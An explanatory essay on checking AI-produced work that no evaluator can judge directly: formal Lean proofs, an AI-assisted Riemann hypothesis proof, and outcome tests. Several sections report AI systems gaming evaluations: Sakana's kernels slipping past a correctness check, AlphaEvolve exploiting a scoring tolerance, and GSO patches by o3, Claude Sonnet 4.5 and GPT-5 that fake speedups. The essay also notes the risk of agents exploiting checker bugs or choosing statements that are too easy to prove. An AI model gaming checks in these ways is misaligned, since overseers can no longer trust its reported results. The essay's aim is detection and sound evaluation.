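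By late 2025, most number theorists outside Mochizuki's circle still considered the conjecture unproved, and Mochizuki had expressed hope that translating the theory into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, might resolve the dispute.

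## What can settle the matter when no evaluator can judge the work directly?

Mochizuki's hope for Lean is reasonable because a proof checker's result doesn't depend on anyone understanding the theory. Measurements can have the same advantage. A hospital can count how many patients recover on a drug without knowing how the drug works, and a second hospital can repeat the count. Such checks can settle a dispute about work that no evaluator understands, provided they test the disputed claim.

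### Proofs that a computer can check

Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks the proof and accepts a step only if a fixed set of rules allows it. The same rules apply to routine steps and to steps that no mathematician would have thought of.

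Writing proofs in this form used to be slow. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

A month later, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that ruined an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones did not. Lean's kernel would reject any formal step that depended on a wrong sign, which a referee can easily miss. We can infer little from the three withdrawals about the other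 400 or so manuscripts without code, since OpenAI can only withdraw a paper after somebody finds the mistake.

Non-mathematicians can recheck the formal proofs. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading all of them and confirming that they were internally consistent, without understanding any.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It says that all the function's zeros, apart from some trivial ones, lie on a single line.

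Alpöge published the proof only as 17 million lines of Lean code. He first said that a prose version ran to more than 250,000 pages, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and the real figure is 60,000. No referee was going to read a proof of either length.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers verified Alpöge's proof in about a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts had vetted, so Alpöge had to prove a statement that someone else had written. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Two independent tools then confirmed that the final theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers, written in different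 programming languages, accepted the export. The export cannot run any code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere with the checkers.

The variety of checkers matters more than the number of people who ran them. If one kernel had a bug that let a false proof through, everyone who reran that kernel would get the same wrong answer. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that people worried an AI agent might exploit one instead of proving the theorem. He had not seen an agent do this unless somebody asked it to, but he still wrote a checker called con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem. Con-leche was one of the checkers that accepted Alpöge's proof.

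The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately misleading ones. It recommends the strictest of these four checks for them:

| Check | What it newly rules out | What the reader still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Tick marks beside the theorem in the editor | An unfinished proof of that theorem | The files that the proof builds on |
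| A list of the axioms used | Unfinished proofs and extra assumptions further down | That no code slipped a theorem past the kernel |
| Replaying the stored proof through the kernel | Theorems that code inserted without a check | That nobody doctored the stored files or changed what the statement means |
| Comparison with a trusted statement, using several kernels | Altered definitions, hostile code and a bug in only some of the kernels | The trusted statement, Lean's logic, the comparison tool and its sandbox |

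A more mundane mistake is to leave the file containing the main theorem out of the build, and the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* reminds readers to check for this. Very large proofs also take a lot of computing resources to recheck. The Xena post describes how its author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and succeeded only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

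### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Even with the strictest check, a person still has to judge whether the formal statement matches what its author meant. The Xena post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean that looks right at first glance. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

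That mistake would soon be noticed, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose somebody trying to state the twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes are two apart, writes that above any number N there are two different primes p and q with p − q ≤ 2. In Lean's natural numbers, subtraction gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 101 − 211 = 0. Choosing p to be the smaller prime therefore satisfies the condition. Every kernel will accept the proof because it correctly proves the statement as written, and renaming p and q won't expose the problem. A model that earns a reward whenever its proof compiles could easily learn to look for statements like this.

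OpenAI's release shows a more innocent mismatch between papers and their Lean code. Of 290 results with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything, but a reader who counted the whole paper as "checked in Lean" would overestimate how much had been checked.

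Some statements are also very long. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. The definitions needed to understand the statement take up about 5,600 lines, and the Xena post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. The post argues that the best evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it. This is a good argument against most slips, because if a definition described the wrong group, a real one would be missing from the list and the theorem would be false, but it doesn't rule out a slip that makes the theorem easier to prove.

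For the Riemann hypothesis, there was a neat way to check the statement itself. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation gives Robin's inequality, which mathematicians already knew to be equivalent to the hypothesis. It says that for every whole number n above 5,040,

σ(n) < e^γ · n · ln(ln n),

where σ(n) is the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. For n = 10,080, the left side is 39,312 and the right side is about 39,880. A reader can understand this inequality without knowing anything about the zeta function. If Mathlib's definition had accidentally made the hypothesis easy to prove, deriving Robin's inequality from it would have been as hard as proving the real hypothesis. This is a perturbation with proved equivalence, applied to the question instead of the answer.

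De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be intelligible and give people insight, and that 17 million lines of code don't meet that standard. Mathematicians do value insight, and Alpöge himself guesses that most of the code is unnecessary. But the objection is about what else a proof should provide, not whether the theorem is true. The kernel's score fully measures correctness but doesn't measure clarity, which is also part of a proof's quality. A model trained only on that score would not be rewarded for writing proofs that people can read.

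### Loopholes in the measurement

Most work has no formal proof, so testers have to measure what it achieves. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI said its new system wrote GPU kernels that ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's standard operations. Outsiders ran the published kernels and found that one with a reported speedup of 150 times was about three times slower than PyTorch. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that in some cases let kernels avoid the correctness check.

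The outsiders could catch this without understanding an advanced kernel, because they only had to time it with code that the system hadn't optimised against. Rerunning Sakana's own script would have been much less useful, because the loophole was in the script. Some of the progress was genuine, though. Sakana's later research, which used stricter tests and exposed KernelBench's fake speedups, still produced kernels that beat PyTorch, partly by merging operations.

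AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that improves programs by repeatedly changing and rescoring them, exploited loopholes in the scoring of mathematics problems. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev et al., 2025) reports results from 67 problems. One task was to find a polygon in which every corner is equally far from four other corners. The scoring program accepted distances that differed by a tiny amount, so AlphaEvolve put many of the corners in almost exactly the same place.

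The mathematicians could see the trick as soon as they looked at the points. Rotating the figure would not have exposed it, because the bunched points would have stayed bunched. Enlarging the figure a millionfold could have exposed it if the permitted error was a fixed distance, because the small differences between the distances would have grown larger than that error. But the rounding errors in a genuine solution would have grown too. Exact arithmetic is a better remedy because it leaves no margin to exploit.

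The team took similar care with the moving sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can be moved round a right-angled corner in a corridor. A program that checks the sofa's position only at certain moments might not notice if the sofa cuts through a wall between checks, so the team counted only the parts of the sofa that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. AlphaEvolve still rediscovered the best known sofa under this stricter score. Across the 67 problems, it matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several.

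### When the model beats the expert

GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, adds a judge to its measurements. A model's patch must pass the correctness tests and achieve at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. GPT-5 then receives the tests, the expert's patch, the model's patch and a short list of criteria, and judges several times whether the model gamed the benchmark, with the majority verdict deciding the result.

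By this method, about 30% of the models' attempts were exploits, and 18% were exploits that also passed the correctness tests. Only 1% to 5% were exploits that passed those tests and reached the required speed, but those were enough to move OpenAI's o3 from second place to sixth.

Better outcome checks could have caught several of these exploits without a judge. One patch from o3 made Python load a different copy of the NumPy library, so the benchmark never timed the code that o3 was supposed to improve. Rerunning the benchmark on a clean machine and checking which copy Python loads would reveal this. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to detect whether a list of row numbers was consecutive, but its code checked only the first, middle and last numbers. Given rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, the code returns rows 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The benchmark's random lists almost never have this pattern, but a tester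 could easily add some that do.

A third case is less clear-cut. GPT-5 sped up NumPy's exponential function for 16-bit numbers by calculating all the answers in advance and looking them up. There are only 65,536 such numbers, so the table covers every possible input. GSO's developers count this as gaming because the patch speeds up only the case that some tests use and drops other features that NumPy functions normally have. The missing features are a good reason to reject the patch, but the table alone would not be, since a complete table of correct answers can be a good way to make a function faster.

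GSO gives no extra credit for beating the expert, so a patch three times as fast as the expert's passes just like one that reaches 95% of the expert's speed. When a model's patch is better than the expert's, the judge that checks for exploits sees that the model did something the expert didn't, which is true of both exploits and real improvements. GSO's developers tuned the detector by manually checking hundreds of exploits it had flagged, but they give no separate false-alarm rate for legitimate patches that beat the expert's. Until somebody measures that rate, a flag on such a patch is weak evidence of exploitation.

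The expert's patch would be more useful as a source of correct outputs. A tester could run both patches on thousands of new inputs, including some that exercise rarely used features, and compare the outputs. If they match and the model's patch runs faster on a clean machine, its strangeness shouldn't count against it.

### One surprising result, tested in order

Suppose a model writes a new route planner for a delivery company. The planner's routes for 200 past days of orders are 12% shorter than the company's best, and the dispatchers can't see how it shortens them.

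The company should start with a perturbation that it can prove harmless, such as giving every customer a new random number. Renumbering changes no distances, so every plan under the old numbers matches an equally long plan under the new ones. The company also runs the planner several times on the original orders and finds that the saving varies by about half a percentage point. If the saving after renumbering is 11.8%, the company can conclude that the saving doesn't depend on the customer numbers, though it could still depend on other loopholes.

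If the saving falls to 2%, it depends on the customer numbers, but the company still can't conclude that the planner cheated. The planner may have stored good routes for those 200 days. Or perhaps the company numbered its customers district by district, and the planner uses the numbers as a rough map. That would be an advantage for a company that keeps its numbering. Orders placed after the planner was finished can distinguish the two explanations, because the planner can't have stored routes for them.

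Next comes an independent check of the outcome. Somebody who hasn't seen the original scoring code writes a program to add up the distances and confirm that every parcel arrives and no van is overloaded. Then, for 60 days, a coin toss each morning decides whether the drivers use the old planner or the new one. If delivery costs normally vary by about 8% from day to day and each planner gets 30 days, the standard error of the difference is

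8 × √(1/30 + 1/30) ≈ 2.1 percentage points.

A trial of this size could easily confirm a 12% saving but would probably miss one of 1%. If the 12% saving holds up, the company can use the planner on similar days, even though nobody understands the routes. If it disappears, the company should drop the claim, and it can do that without first deciding whether the planner exploited the score or the score left out traffic.

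The trial covers only what the company measured on those 60 days, so a critic, such as a second model, should now look for problems elsewhere. It might object that one island gets no deliveries for a week if the ferry is cancelled. The company can test this by running the planner on a day without a ferry. If the objection is right, the company has a specific fault to fix, but the saving on ordinary days is unaffected. Disproving the objection would not rule out other faults. If the critic finds no faults, that is reassuring only to the extent that it has found faults people planted in similar plans.

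Judged perturbations come last. The company might ask a language model to rate the planner's written explanation of its routes, then turn the bullet points into paragraphs and ask again. If the rating drops from 8 to 5, the company should find out why. The bullet points may have hidden a missing reason, or the rewrite may have lost one. The drop alone doesn't justify rejecting the planner, calling it an exploit or penalising the model in training, and a steady rating doesn't justify accepting the planner. If the road trial has already confirmed the saving, a drop is mainly a reason to examine the explanation and the judge.

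If this order were reversed, a false alarm could eliminate the planner before it was tested on the road. Reversing it is tempting because a language model can rate a hundred rewrites in the time it takes to plan a road trial.

### Work with no strong check

Suppose the model proposes a 30-year plan for a country's electricity grid. Nobody can formally state what makes the plan good and then prove that it is. The outcome arrives decades after the decision, and because the country can follow only one plan, and only once, nobody will see how the alternatives would have turned out. A critic can check the price of a power line or the capacity of a dam, but may have no comparable way to check whether the whole plan is wise. Diplomatic strategy and deciding which line of basic research to fund for a generation have the same problem.

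The government can ask for predictions that it can check sooner, such as how much demand in one region will grow in two years. Accurate predictions would show that the model has learned something about the grid, but a plan based on correct predictions for the next two years can still turn out badly over the following 28. The government can also build the grid in stages and put off the steps it can't reverse, so that it sees some of the outcomes while it can still change the plan.
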